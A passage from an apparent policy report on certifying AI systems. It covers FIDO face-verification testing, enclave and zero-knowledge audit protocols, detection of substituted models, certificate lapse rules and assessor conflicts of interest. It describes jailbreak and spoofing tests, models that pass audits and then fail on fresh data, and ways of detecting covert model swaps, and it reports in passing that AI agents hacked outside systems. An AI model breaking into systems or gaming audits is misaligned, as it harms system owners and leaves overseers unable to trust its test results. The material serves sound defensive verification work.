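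Combining characteristics makes the groups smaller still. Three age groups, two genders and three bands of skin tone give 18 combinations, so a test with 245 people has about 14 in each. A test that leaves out the combinations can miss the people who fare worst. *Adversarial Robustness of VAEs across Intersectional Subgroups* (2024) examined variational autoencoders, models that compress pictures and then rebuild them. Attacks disrupted pictures of older men and women more than those of younger ones, and the training data had too few pictures of older women for the model to handle them stably. Group size was not the only cause, because a large group can also be vulnerable if its members look very different from each other. Collecting more pictures of older women might therefore reduce the problem but not solve it. Brito and colleagues did not test combinations, so their study does not show,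 for example, how well chatbots protect Black women.

Results in one language do not fully apply to another. The gap between the best and worst protected groups in the table is 20 points in English and 9 in Portuguese. Brito and colleagues used texts written in each language, because what counts as an insult depends on the culture and can be lost in translation. The relevant groups also differ, and only their Portuguese test includes immigrants and older people. A chatbot's certificate therefore has to name the languages and groups tested, and users of any other language should assume that the chatbot has not been tested in theirs.

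### The FIDO Alliance's certificate

The FIDO Alliance is an industry association that develops ways of signing in without passwords. Its Face Verification Certification covers systems that check people's identity remotely, for instance when they open a bank account. The user photographs an identity document, or lets the phone read its chip, and then takes a selfie. The system decides whether the two faces match and whether the selfie comes from a live person. A separate certificate covers whether the document is genuine.

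Version 4.1 of the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) sets out the tests. The Alliance's *Face Verification Resource Documentation* still listed this version as active in August 2026. There are two levels.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the accuracy test | 25 | 100 |
| Attempts by the rightful person | 250 | 1,000 |
| False rejection rate | Below 7% | Below 7%, or 5% when reading the chip |
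| False acceptance rate | Below 1% | Below 0.033% |
| People in the spoofing test | 15 | 15 |
| Spoofs accepted, each type of attack | At most 7% | At most 7% |
| Spoofs accepted, all types together | Below 4% | Below 4% |

Each person makes ten attempts, with changes in lighting, pose or expression. To measure false acceptances, the laboratory compares the stored selfies with other people's documents by computer. The limits for both error rates apply to the upper end of an 80 percent confidence interval, so the measured rates have to be somewhat lower than the limits.

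Level 1 is a weak test of false acceptances. Twenty-five people make only 300 different pairs, and even if the system confuses none of them, the cautious estimate of the false acceptance rate is 0.54 percent. The developer must also attest to a rate of 1 in 10,000 or lower, using its own data. The laboratory reviews the developer's report and checks whether its own results are consistent with it, but does not repeat the larger test, which would need 245 people according to FIDO's table.

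#### Spoofing attacks

The laboratory chooses 14 types of attack and makes one spoof of each type for each of the 15 people. It presents every spoof ten times, for a total of 2,100 attempts. At most 10 of the 150 attempts with any one type may succeed. Without this separate limit, a system that always accepted one kind of mask could still have a good overall result if it did well against the other 13 types.

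FIDO sorts the attacks by how much time, skill and equipment they take:

- Level A attacks take up to a day and no expertise. Examples are a printed photograph, a photograph on a phone screen, and a deepfake video made with a cheap tool from a single picture. The test includes six types.
- Level B attacks take up to a week and some skill. Examples are a paper mask, a video of the victim, and a cheap deepfake made from several pictures or a video. The test includes eight types.
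- Level C attacks take longer and need an expert. Examples are silicone masks, 3D-printed faces and more sophisticated deepfakes. The test includes none of them.

Four of the eight Level B types must be tailored to the product's technology, which makes them similar to the adaptive attacks that chatbot defences also need to be tested against. But the laboratory must give the developer the recipes and materials well before the test. The developer could prepare for exactly these attacks, so the product might perform better in the test than against an attacker with their own recipe.

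Another large gap in the attack test is that the laboratory does not try injection attacks, in which the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds a fake video directly into the system. The developer only has to document its protection against them, and the laboratory checks the documentation.

#### The bias test

The bias test is optional. A developer that chooses it needs 245 participants, who report their own age, gender and skin tone. The false rejection rate must be below 6 percent in each of three age groups, for men and for women, and in each of three bands of the Monk scale, a ten-step scale of skin tones. Participants can choose "other" as their gender, but FIDO does not analyse results for that group because it expects too few people in it.

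In an article on the scheme, the FIDO Alliance says it compares each group with a fixed limit because the groups may have only 50 or so members. It chose 6 percent so that the chance of wrongly finding a group different is below 5 percent. This protects developers from false alarms, but it also allows real differences to go undetected. If 50 people in each of two groups each make ten attempts, the system could reject 3 of the 500 attempts in one group and 29 in the other, nearly ten times as many, and still pass in both.

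It is reasonable to measure false rejections first. The same article mentions Uber drivers from ethnic minorities in Britain who took legal action in 2021, claiming they lost their work because the company's software could not recognise them. However, the bias test leaves out false acceptances, so it would not detect a group whose accounts are easier for strangers to enter. FIDO also sets no limit by group in the spoofing test, and 15 people would be too few to apply one. The scheme tests for attacks and bias separately, so it does not cover bias under attack, which is where the 20-point gap in the worked example appeared.

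The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometric Certification FAQ* says the face verification programme assesses performance by skin tone, age and gender, but doesn't mention that developers can skip this assessment. A reader could easily conclude that every certified product has passed it.

#### The laboratory and recertification

Laboratories accredited by FIDO do the testing, but they do not issue the certificates. FIDO approves the test plan in advance, and its secretariat later reviews the laboratory's report and decides whether the product passes. The developer must use a single matching threshold throughout the test, so it cannot apply a strict setting to spoofs and a lenient one to genuine users. The laboratory sends the full report to the developer and FIDO and may not show it to anyone else, though the developer may publish it.

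Under the FIDO Alliance's certification policy (2024), a certificate lasts three years, after which the developer has another six months to complete a new certification. If the developer changes the hardware, finds a software vulnerability or makes a significant software update, it has to submit an impact analysis. Depending on the change, the product may need no further test, a limited check called delta certification, or a completely new certification. Delta certification does not extend the expiry date. A new product that uses the certified functions unchanged can get a derivative certificate on the developer's assurance, which FIDO reviews.

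FIDO can also suspend a certificate, after at least 30 days' notice, and revoke it if the suspension lasts more than 180 days. It does not announce suspensions, but the product disappears from the public list, so a customer who does not check the list again will not find out.

### What the public sees of one certified product

Dynamic Liveness, made by the British company iProov, was the first product to get the certificate, in July 2024. The certificate from the FIDO Alliance (2024) and the FIDO Alliance's public register together fill in part of the eight fields of a model certificate:

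| Field | What the public can see for iProov |
|---|---|
| Model version | Dynamic Liveness v9.0.3 |
| Attacks | Only the version of the requirements, not the 14 types used |
| Accuracy | False rejections 0.14%, false acceptances 0.021%, spoofs accepted 0.00% |
| Defences | No description |
| Bias | Nothing |
| Assessor | Ingenium Biometrics tested the product, FIDO approved the result |
| Date | Tested June 2024, expires January 2028 |
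| Limits | Level 1, with photographs of passports and driving licences |

These results are very good and well inside the Level 1 limits. The zero for spoofs applies to attacks of Levels A and B and does not prove that the system can't be fooled. The version number appears only in the register, although FIDO's policy requires it on the certificate. The expiry date is three and a half years after the issue date, so it seems to include the six-month grace period. One of the four editors of the current requirements is from iProov, which is a reason to value the separate laboratory.

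In September 2026, the register listed face verification products from five companies, and none of the entries gave results by age, gender or skin tone. The public therefore cannot tell whether a developer skipped the bias test, failed it, or passed it without publishing the figures. Yet Biometric Update's *BixeLab joins FIDO Face Verification program, certifies Aware* (2025) reported that a product from another company, Aware, was certified as meeting FIDO's standards for "biometric performance, security and fairness". It also reported that the product resists injection attacks, which FIDO checks only by reviewing documents.

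The same article gives Aware's false non-match rate as zero, while the register gives a false rejection rate of 3.60 percent, or 9 rejections in 250 attempts. Both may be correct. A false non-match is a failed comparison between two pictures of the same person, whereas FIDO's false rejection rate also includes people turned away because the system never got a usable picture. FIDO's rate is the relevant one for someone trying to open a bank account. Knowing which groups the rejected people belonged to would be more useful still.

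### Which of these conditions chatbots lack

Face verification is one narrow task. The laboratory recruits the test subjects, so it knows whose face is in each picture and whether the system's answer is right. People have tried to fool these systems with masks and photographs for years, so FIDO can list the main types of attack and rank them by difficulty. Even this list has to be updated, as it was in 2023 when FIDO added deepfakes.

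A general chatbot does thousands of tasks, and for many of them people disagree about what a good answer is. Its assessor therefore has to rely on a judge, and according to *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), the choice of judge affects how much a defence seems to help. An assessor of a face verification system doesn't need a judge to tell whether the system accepted a spoof.

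Chatbots also have nothing quite like FIDO's fixed threshold. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) tested seven models with three jailbreak methods, changing only the model's state within each combination. In 18 of the 21 combinations, at least one other state was easier to attack than the default, often by a wide margin. Testing several states makes it more likely that one will look worse by chance, but chance is less likely to explain a wide margin. A certificate based on the default state alone could therefore be too favourable.

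Jailbreaks are also much easier to invent than silicone masks, so any list of them will become outdated sooner. The groups to compare for bias are harder to define, because a chatbot can treat people differently according to how they write, which language they use or whom they ask about.

Some of FIDO's methods would still work for a narrower claim, such as how reliably a chatbot refuses to write abuse about listed groups in listed languages. People could check a sample of the judge's decisions for each group. FIDO's limit for each type of attack would be especially useful, because defence rates can differ widely between types. In the English test by Brito and colleagues, the average defence rate was about 39 percent when the jailbreak disguised the request in another format or language, but about 7 percent when it presented the abuse as an exercise in logic.

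## Checking that the certificate is true of the model in use

iProov's certificate covers version 9.0.3 of its software, but someone opening a bank account cannot tell which version the bank's app is running. A certificate leaves three questions open, and a good answer to one does not settle the others:

- Did the assessor run the stated test on the stated model and get the stated result?
- Would the model do as well on new data of the same kind?
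- Is the model that users reach the one that the assessor tested?

### Commitments, proofs and trusted hardware

A cryptographic commitment is a short string of characters that identifies a model. The developer produces it by putting the model's file and a secret random number through a mathematical function, then publishes it. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) requires the commitment to be binding, so that nobody can feasibly find a second model that matches the same string, and hiding, so that the string reveals nothing about the model. An assessor can print the string in the certificate's version field, where it is far more precise than a name like "v9.0.3", because the string no longer matches if the developer changes even one number in the model.

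A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could use one to show that the model behind a published fingerprint classified 940 of 1,000 pictures correctly. The developer runs the model, turns the steps of the computation into equations, and computes a short proof that all the equations hold. The assessor can check this proof without seeing the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

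Such a proof verifies the arithmetic but not the choice of test. A developer that ran a weak attack could truthfully prove high accuracy under it, so the assessor still has to choose the attacks.

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed-off part of a computer. The hardware encrypts its memory, so even the computer's owner cannot read or change what runs inside. When the enclave starts, the hardware takes a fingerprint of the loaded software and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. This signed report is called an attestation. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, lists three checks for whoever receives one:

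1. The signature must trace back to the manufacturer.
2. The fingerprint must match software that the recipient already trusts.
3. The report must contain a random number that the recipient has just sent, which stops anyone from replaying an old report.

Bicakci's design is for a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications. The signed record covers the scoring rules and the prompt template as well as the model, since a change to either could alter the scores. For the same reason, a chatbot's certificate needs fingerprints of the system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions to the model) and of the filters. Bicakci stresses that an attestation identifies what ran but is not evidence that the model made a good decision.

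### Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves to connect a test result to the answers that users later receive. Their protocol lets a developer and an assessor work together without trusting each other:

1. The assessor and a regulator agree on the test program and the test data.
2. An enclave starts, creates an encryption key and publishes an attestation of its software and key. The developer and the assessor both check this.
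3. The developer sends the encrypted model, and the assessor sends the encrypted test. Neither sees what the other has sent.
4. The enclave decrypts both and runs the test in an isolated compartment, so that neither the model nor the test program can tamper with the rest of the enclave. It releases a single overall result.
5. The enclave signs a statement that links this result to the fingerprints of the model, the test program and the test data. The statement goes into a public log.
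6. To serve users, a new enclave downloads the statement from the log and loads the model. If the model's fingerprint differs from the one in the statement, the enclave shuts down.
7. The user's software checks the enclave's attestation and sends an encrypted prompt. The answer comes back with a signed statement that ties together the prompt, the answer, the model and the test result.

Users can keep the final statement and show it to a regulator if the answer reveals a flaw in the audit. The protocol also catches honest mistakes, such as a deployer installing the wrong version.

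#### The prototype

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model with 8 billion weights. These enclaves have no graphics processors (GPUs), so the team ran the model on an ordinary processor and compressed its weights to 4 bits each to fit in memory. They ran 500 prompts from each of three tests. In the table, a token is a word or part of a word.

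| | Enclave | Ordinary processor, no enclave | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct on multiple-choice questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

According to the paper's table, running in the enclave takes about 48 times as long as running on a GPU. The paper gives the overhead as 21.7 times, but that is the ratio for an ordinary processor without an enclave. Most of the slowdown comes from not using a GPU, since the enclave itself reduced the speed by only a tenth.

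In the earlier example, a chatbot faces 10,000 jailbreak attempts. If each answer is 300 tokens long, generating them all would take the prototype 19 days and cost about $174, compared with four hours and less than $4 on the GPU. Even $174 is small next to an assessor's wages, but 19 days is a long time to test a small model. If another language model judges the answers, it must also run in an enclave for the signed statement to cover its verdicts.

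Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves with GPUs to cut the overhead to about five times. In 2025 they wrote that these enclaves did not yet support several GPUs at once, which ruled out large models. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that removes this limit by extending the protection across several GPUs and encrypting the links between them.

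A certificate should name the version of the model that the assessor tested and apply only to that version. An enclave can attest that it made a compressed model from the full one, but this establishes only where the compressed model came from. Schnabl and colleagues treat it as enough to make an audit of one a valid approximation of the other. In their prototype, the two versions differed by 7.5 points on the multiple-choice questions, partly because the compressed one also ran with a different context size.

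#### Who has to be trusted

Everyone involved has to trust the maker of the hardware, in this case Amazon. A developer could repeat the audit on several makers' enclaves and let each reader decide which to believe. This makes a false result more likely to be noticed, but a flaw in any one enclave could leak the model or the test, and researchers have repeatedly found such flaws. Since an attestation identifies the enclave's software, readers can at least reject results from a version with a known weakness.

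Consumers have to rely on software to do the checking for them. If that software is the deployer's own app, a dishonest deployer could make it report success every time. Someone else needs to do the check, such as the maker of the phone or browser, or an assessor who uses the product as an ordinary customer.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how to check small parts of the computation when a model is too large for the available enclave. The provider runs the model on its normal machines, saves the intermediate results between blocks of layers, and sends the client fingerprints of those results. The client then picks some blocks at random, and an enclave recomputes them and compares the results. The provider doesn't know which blocks the client will pick, so it cannot compute only those correctly. If a tenth of the blocks are wrong, 20 random checks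 will find at least one 88 percent of the time.

### How large a model a zero-knowledge proof can cover

Zero-knowledge proofs do not require trust in a hardware maker, but they take far more computing. The table uses figures from *Sable* (2026), which presents a proof system of the same name and compares it with others. Times are in milliseconds per token for each billion weights the model uses.

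| System | Model size | Proving time | Hides the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion weights | 30.2 | Yes |
| FlashProve, 2026 | About 400 billion, only some of them used for each token | 0.56 | Yes |
| *Sable*, 2026 | 32 billion | 0.48 to 0.75 | No |

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) describes FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that a given response came from it. Proving time per weight has fallen about fiftyfold since 2024, partly because of faster hardware. Model size alone is therefore less of an obstacle than it was when the limit was 13 billion weights.

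Text length and proving time still limit these proofs. FlashProve works with a context of 1,024 tokens, which is shorter than many system prompts and conversations. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as the model normally takes to read the same text. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that published systems take 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token. At those rates, the 3 million tokens in the jailbreak example would take between 17 hours and 31 days to prove, depending on the system and the model.

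Song also points out that these systems prove the computation for a version of the model that uses whole numbers or a fixed number of decimal places. Companies serve models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently, and on long texts the two versions can diverge. An honest provider might then be unable to prove that a genuine response came from its model.

Song's own system avoids the rounding problem by recalculating each part it checks from the floating-point inputs that the served model actually used, and accepting differences small enough to come from rounding. To reduce the work, it checks only a random sample of the computation, which makes the result a weaker claim. With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation every time and still pass. Lowering this limit to a tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073, and each proof then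 takes about 6.6 times as much work. Song argues that the default is enough for the most common ways of cheating, because swapping the whole model makes every part of the computation wrong.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) also checks only a sample of the computation. A full zkLLM proof for a model with 7 billion weights took 388 seconds, whereas this method took a few milliseconds to commit to the computation and even less to open a sampled part. However, each proof reveals some of the model's weights and intermediate results, so developers who want to keep their models secret may object.

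For now, enclaves are more practical than zero-knowledge proofs for a complete test of a large chatbot. They also suit white-box attacks, because the assessor's program could use the model's gradients inside the enclave without the assessor seeing the weights. Zero-knowledge proofs are more realistic for small classifiers and for spot checks on single responses.

### Testing on fresh data after the commitment

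An accurate record of a test can still mislead. Luck and colleagues showed that a model can score over 99 percent in an audit and under 30 percent on new data of the same kind. Neither a proof nor an enclave prevents this by itself, because the model did get the audited score.

Their remedy is to fix the order of events:

1. The developer commits to the finished model and sends the fingerprint to the assessor.
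2. Only then does the assessor draw the test cases, at random, from the kind of data that the certificate is about. The cases must be independent of both the model and its training data.
3. The developer proves that the committed model meets the pass mark on these cases.
4. The assessor signs the fingerprint, and the deployer may serve only the model that matches it.

The developer cannot change the model after seeing the test cases, so it cannot adapt the model to them. In Luck and colleagues' version, step 3 uses a zero-knowledge proof. An enclave could replace the proof if the reader trusts the hardware.

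They also work out how many cases the assessor needs. Let t be the error rate the developer claims and δ a margin. The model passes if its error on n fresh cases is at most t + δ. A model whose true error is t or lower fails with a probability of at most 2·exp(−2nδ²). The same limit applies to the probability of passing a model whose true error is above t + 2δ.

Suppose a developer claims that its classifier gets 6 percent of clean pictures wrong. With 10,000 fresh pictures and a margin of 2 points, the pass mark is 8 percent. The chance of failing a model that meets the claim is then below 0.1 percent, and so is the chance of passing a model whose true error is above 10 percent. For the same confidence, a margin of 1 point would require 40,000 pictures. With only 1,000 pictures, the margin would be about 6 points, so a pass would support only a claim that the error is below about 18 percent.

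A certificate should not rest on test data that the developer could see before finishing the model. This rules out some convenient tests, such as the RobustBench leaderboard, which is useful for research but uses public pictures. Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published schemes for certifying models with cryptography and found six at least partly vulnerable. Many of the schemes do not specify when the developer gets to see the test data.

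Secret tests also lose their value with use, because when an assessor tests a chatbot over the internet, every request passes through the developer's servers, and the developer can keep a copy. Luck and colleagues say assessors can keep gathering new data, use further cryptography to hide the data during the audit, or check the model continuously on what real users send. Gathering new data is the simplest option but costs money every time, and checking users' data raises privacy questions. An enclave that conceals the test from the developer would also help. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) is about audits of this type, which keep the model secret from the assessor and the test secret from the developer.

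### Detecting a substituted model from outside

Song lists ways a provider can save money without telling its customers. The provider can serve a smaller or more heavily compressed model, skip some layers, cut off the beginning of a long conversation, allow less reasoning, or reuse an old answer to a similar question. A user who sees a single answer will rarely notice.

The best evidence that substitution happens comes from unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 services that claim to resell access to well-known models and found 187 research papers that had used them. They examined three of the services in detail. Of 24 model endpoints (the addresses where software sends requests), 11 failed an identity check and another three deviated substantially from the official model. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored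 84 percent through Google's own service and about 37 percent through the resellers. These figures come from a grey market and do not measure how often established deployers swap models.

An assessor can look for substitution with ordinary requests. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, rely on the fact that language models have habits. Asked to pick a random number from a list, each model favours certain numbers. The test uses five questions of this kind:

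1. The assessor asks a trusted copy of the model each question 1,000 times and stores how often it gives each answer.
2. The assessor asks the suspect service each question 50 times, or 250 requests in all.
3. For every question, a statistical test gives the probability of a difference at least this large if both services behave alike.
4. A formula combines the five probabilities in a way that gives most weight to the strongest evidence, so that uninformative questions do not drown out a revealing one.

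Miao and colleagues tried this with 16 models, which gives 240 ways to serve one in place of another. For most pairs, the combined probability averaged between 0.001 and 0.0001, far below the usual threshold of 0.05. The hardest pair to tell apart averaged about 0.005. For the four models in their cost analysis, a check cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, plus at most 96 cents for the stored answers, which the assessor can reuse.

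For those four models, the test gave the right verdict more than 99.5 percent of the time. That is a strong result for detection, but the average covers 15 substitutes and only one honest service, so it is a poor measure of false accusations. A test that caught every substitute and wrongly accused the honest service 8 percent of the time would also score 99.5 percent. At a threshold of 0.05, an assessor should expect about one in 20 checks of an honest service to end in a false accusation.

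Other tests also detect whole-model swaps well. *KBF* (2026) detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved the provider money and flagged none of 16 honest services. *AgentProv* (2026) checks which tools a model chooses when working as an agent, and detected all 630 substitutions tested. It also warns that tests based on a model's text can flag honest providers.

A provider trying to avoid detection would swap the model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, is designed to detect such partial swaps. It measures how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it, adjusts for settings that honest providers vary, and counts the answers that are still very surprising. Across 26 services that appeared honest, it raised a false alarm at most 6.9 percent of the time. When a substitute handled a tenth of 200 requests, it had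 at least a 69 percent chance of detecting the swap in 13 of 16 test settings.

In one of the other three settings, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform with ordinary user settings. *API-TAIL* never detected the substitute when it handled a tenth of the requests, and detected it only 7 percent of the time when it handled a quarter. This matters a great deal for certificates because a deployer that quietly went back to an older, uncertified version for some users could escape detection. The test also requires the claimed model's weights, which an assessor may not have.

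Providers may also recognise the test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Outside queries are therefore best used as a cheap first check, with an enclave or a proof to settle disputed cases.

### When a certificate should lapse

Zhang and colleagues note that a service may pass a check and then change its model the next day. A certificate needs rules for what ends it, and the four most important triggers call for different responses.

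| Trigger | Effect on the certificate | What restores it |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | Does not cover the new version | Full test on fresh data |
| Changed system prompt, filter or reasoning setting | Provisional for a few weeks | Short comparison with the old version |
| New class of attack | Carries a warning that the attack is untested | Test with the new attack |
| Fixed date | Expires | Full test on fresh data |

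A certificate most clearly stops applying when the model's weights change, because the fingerprint no longer matches. This rule has to cover further training and compression, even if the developer keeps the product's name.

Changing the system prompt or a filter can change a model's results even though its weights stay the same. Miao and colleagues found that even minor changes to the settings made some models look like different ones. But cancelling the certificate at once would be a mistake, because developers sometimes have to change a filter within hours to stop a new jailbreak, and a rule that punished this would encourage them to leave the weakness in place. Making the certificate provisional for a short period avoids this problem, provided that the developer reports the change on the day it happens.

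After a new class of attack appears, a certificate's figures are still true of the attacks the assessor tried, but most readers will take them as a statement about security today. New wording for an old jailbreak should not count as a new class, because certificates would then lapse within a week. A scheme could set a threshold, for example that the attack lowers the share of safe answers by at least 10 percentage points on several certified models.

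The fixed date covers anything that nobody reported or noticed. FIDO's three years may suit face verification but are too long for chatbots, because new jailbreaks appear much faster than new masks. Six months would be a reasonable starting point, though this is a judgment. EU law sets its own limits for some systems.

### Retesting, suspension and withdrawal

A short retest should compare the old and new settings on the same fresh requests, so that harder requests are not mistaken for a worse product. Suppose the chatbot described earlier, which gave 91 percent safe answers under attack, gets a new filter. The assessor sends 1,000 new harmful requests to both versions, each with one jailbreak chosen at random. The margin of error on each version's share of safe answers is about 1.8 percentage points. If the new version does clearly worse, it needs a full test. The assessor should also compare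 how often the two versions refuse harmless requests.

Between retests, the assessor can query the service from outside every week for a few cents. About one check in 20 of an honest service will raise a false alarm, so a single alarm should lead only to a second check. If the two checks are independent, both will raise false alarms about once in 400 times. After a second alarm, the assessor should ask the deployer for an explanation and an attestation from an enclave, and suspend the certificate if neither arrives within a few days.

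A suspended certificate does not count for the time being. Suspension suits cases where the facts are uncertain or the developer can fix the fault, such as an overdue retest or a filter that someone switched off by accident. Withdrawal is permanent and suits cases where a deployer knowingly served another model, a developer gave the assessor false information, or a product failed its full retest. If an enclave has a flaw, the developer may have done nothing wrong, so the assessor should suspend the results that depend on that enclave and repeat the tests on sound hardware. Assessors who depend on the developer's fees may hesitate to take any of these steps, so the scheme needs rules that leave them little discretion.

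Every decision should be recorded in a public register. For each certificate, the register should give the model's fingerprint, the products that use the model, the current status, the date of the last change and a one-sentence reason for it. Unlike FIDO's list, the register should keep suspended and withdrawn certificates visible, so that people who relied on a product can find out when its figures stopped being valid.

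Schnabl and colleagues' public log would be a good basis, but it records only that a model got a certain result, so software that checked only the log would keep accepting a certificate after it was withdrawn. Before relying on a certificate, an app or browser should also check the certificate's current status with the register, which should sign and date each reply. Without the date, a deployer could save a reply from before the withdrawal and keep showing it to users.

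## Who tests, who pays and who checks the assessor

An assessor that suspends a certificate may lose the business of the developer that paid for it. That developer can take its next model to a more lenient assessor, and other developers may follow. Readers of a certificate therefore need to know who issued it, who paid for the tests, and who could act against the issuer for a careless or dishonest result.

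### Possible issuers

Four kinds of organisation could test a model and publish the result. The table shows the usual arrangement for each, though a contract or law can change it.

| Issuer | Access to the model | Independence | Who pays | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Complete | None | The developer, at the lowest cost | Complete, including the freedom to say nothing |
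| Paid private assessor | Whatever the contract allows | Weak if the client chooses and pays | The developer, through fees | Set by the contract |
| State laboratory | Set by law or by agreement | Strong towards the company, weak towards the government | Taxpayers | Free of the company, but subject to official secrecy |
| Non-profit evaluator | Whatever the developer grants | No fees, but donors and future access matter | Donors, sometimes with free use of the developer's models | Negotiated, usually with redactions |

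The main weakness of a developer's own declaration is that outsiders cannot distinguish a company that found no problem from one that found a problem and kept quiet. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) makes this point about the summer of 2026, when models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta hacked outside systems. The public knows about these failures only because the companies disclosed them. Freedman has a stake in the argument because he runs Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, but the argument is hard to dispute.

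Developers see outside testing as an addition to their own. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm safety claims and supplement the company's expertise, "where appropriate". This arrangement makes sense for finding faults early, since the developer's staff work with the model every day, but it is less useful to the public if the developer decides when outside testing is appropriate. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims still rely entirely on the companies' own evaluations or on vendors they select. That is slightly overstated, because security companies such as Cisco also test models that anyone can pay to use, though they cannot see the defences from inside.

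A state laboratory, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, does not depend on a developer's fees, but its government may want the country's AI industry to succeed, or may be a large customer for the model being tested. The government may also keep the most interesting findings secret.

*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed another kind of issuer, an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which American brokers fund to regulate themselves. Such a body would probably get good access to its members' models, since they would have agreed to give it. Its independence would depend on who appointed its managers and whether a member could leave after a bad result.

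### When the tested firm pays

Suppose an assessor charges $100,000 for a full test, and certificates last six months. A client that keeps its certificate current pays $200,000 a year. Even if the contract does not mention results, the assessor knows that a bad one could end this income. Banning higher fees for a pass would remove the crudest incentive, but not this one.

The incentive gets stronger if the assessor also sells the client something else. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron while also consulting for it. An AI assessor that sold filters to the developers it certified would be in a similar position, because it could lose the filter sales too if it issued a harsh certificate.

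One remedy is to have someone other than the developer choose the assessor. Developers could pay into a common fund, and its managers could assign an assessor to each model. Assessors would then not risk losing clients by being strict. The Federation of American Scientists wants its clearinghouse to handle both funding and accreditation. Anthropic has also suggested government money or pooled funding, according to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The fund's managers would also need to be independent, but one fund is easier to watch than dozens of private contracts.

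Non-profit evaluators avoid fees but can still depend on the developers they assess. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the inquiry used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, and that METR ran it on a model from the same family as the attacking agents. Credits are less tempting than cash because they can't be used for salaries. Still, METR could hardly have done the work on this scale if OpenAI had refused to provide them.

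The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators, has written its own independence standard, AEF-1. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) lists gaps in it. The standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Evaluators must disclose ownership by a competitor, but the standard does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. Donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The standard also cannot stop evaluators from worrying that they won't be invited back after a harsh report.

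Bak-Coleman illustrates this with an invented evaluator who co-founded an AI company, gave his shares to his sister, and now tests the company with money from their father's charity. During the test, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. The example shows what the standard would allow, not that any real evaluator has softened a finding. Several gaps would be easy to close. A certificate could name the assessor's main donors and the donors' holdings in AI companies, and an assessor could bar its staff from joining a developer for a year after testing its model.

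### What happened with website trust seals

Lenient assessors also affect who applies for a certificate. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) studies this effect in the privacy seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors. The best-known seal came from TRUSTe, which charged the sites it certified and did little to verify that they deserved the seal.

Edelman checked which of more than half a million popular websites had a TRUSTe seal and compared the results with ratings from SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's software downloaded programs from websites to look for spyware, and signed up with new email addresses to see how much spam arrived. Of the sites with a seal, 5.4 percent were untrustworthy by these tests, compared with 2.5 percent of the others, so a visitor should have been more wary of a site with the seal.

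The difference remained when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites, which have more opportunities to misbehave and were more likely to have seals. By contrast, sites certified by BBBOnline, a rival seal with stricter checks, were slightly more trustworthy than average.

The likely explanation is that a well-known honest shop gains little from a seal, while an operator who plans to install spyware needs to look respectable. If almost every applicant gets the seal, dishonest operators have more reason to apply than honest ones. A strict check reverses this, because a dishonest operator would pay for the test and then fail it.

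TRUSTe certified that sites followed their published privacy policies, which is not exactly what the study tested. A site could follow its policy and still send a great deal of spam. For AI certificates, the result applies best to the many small companies that build products on other people's models. Only a handful of developers make the leading chatbots, and they already have reputations to protect. A small company selling an unknown companion app would gain much more from a seal, and the worst of these companies would probably be the first to apply to a lenient certifier.

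### California's two laws

California has started to regulate assessors through two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. SB 813 lets the state designate expert assessors, which it calls independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors.

| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the state | 1 January 2028, for the designation rules | 1 January 2029, for the register |
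| Must assessors take part? | No | Yes, to offer or conduct a covered audit from 2029 |
| Must developers get assessed? | No | No |
| Rule on conflicts | No pay that depends on the result | No job talks with the client during the audit |
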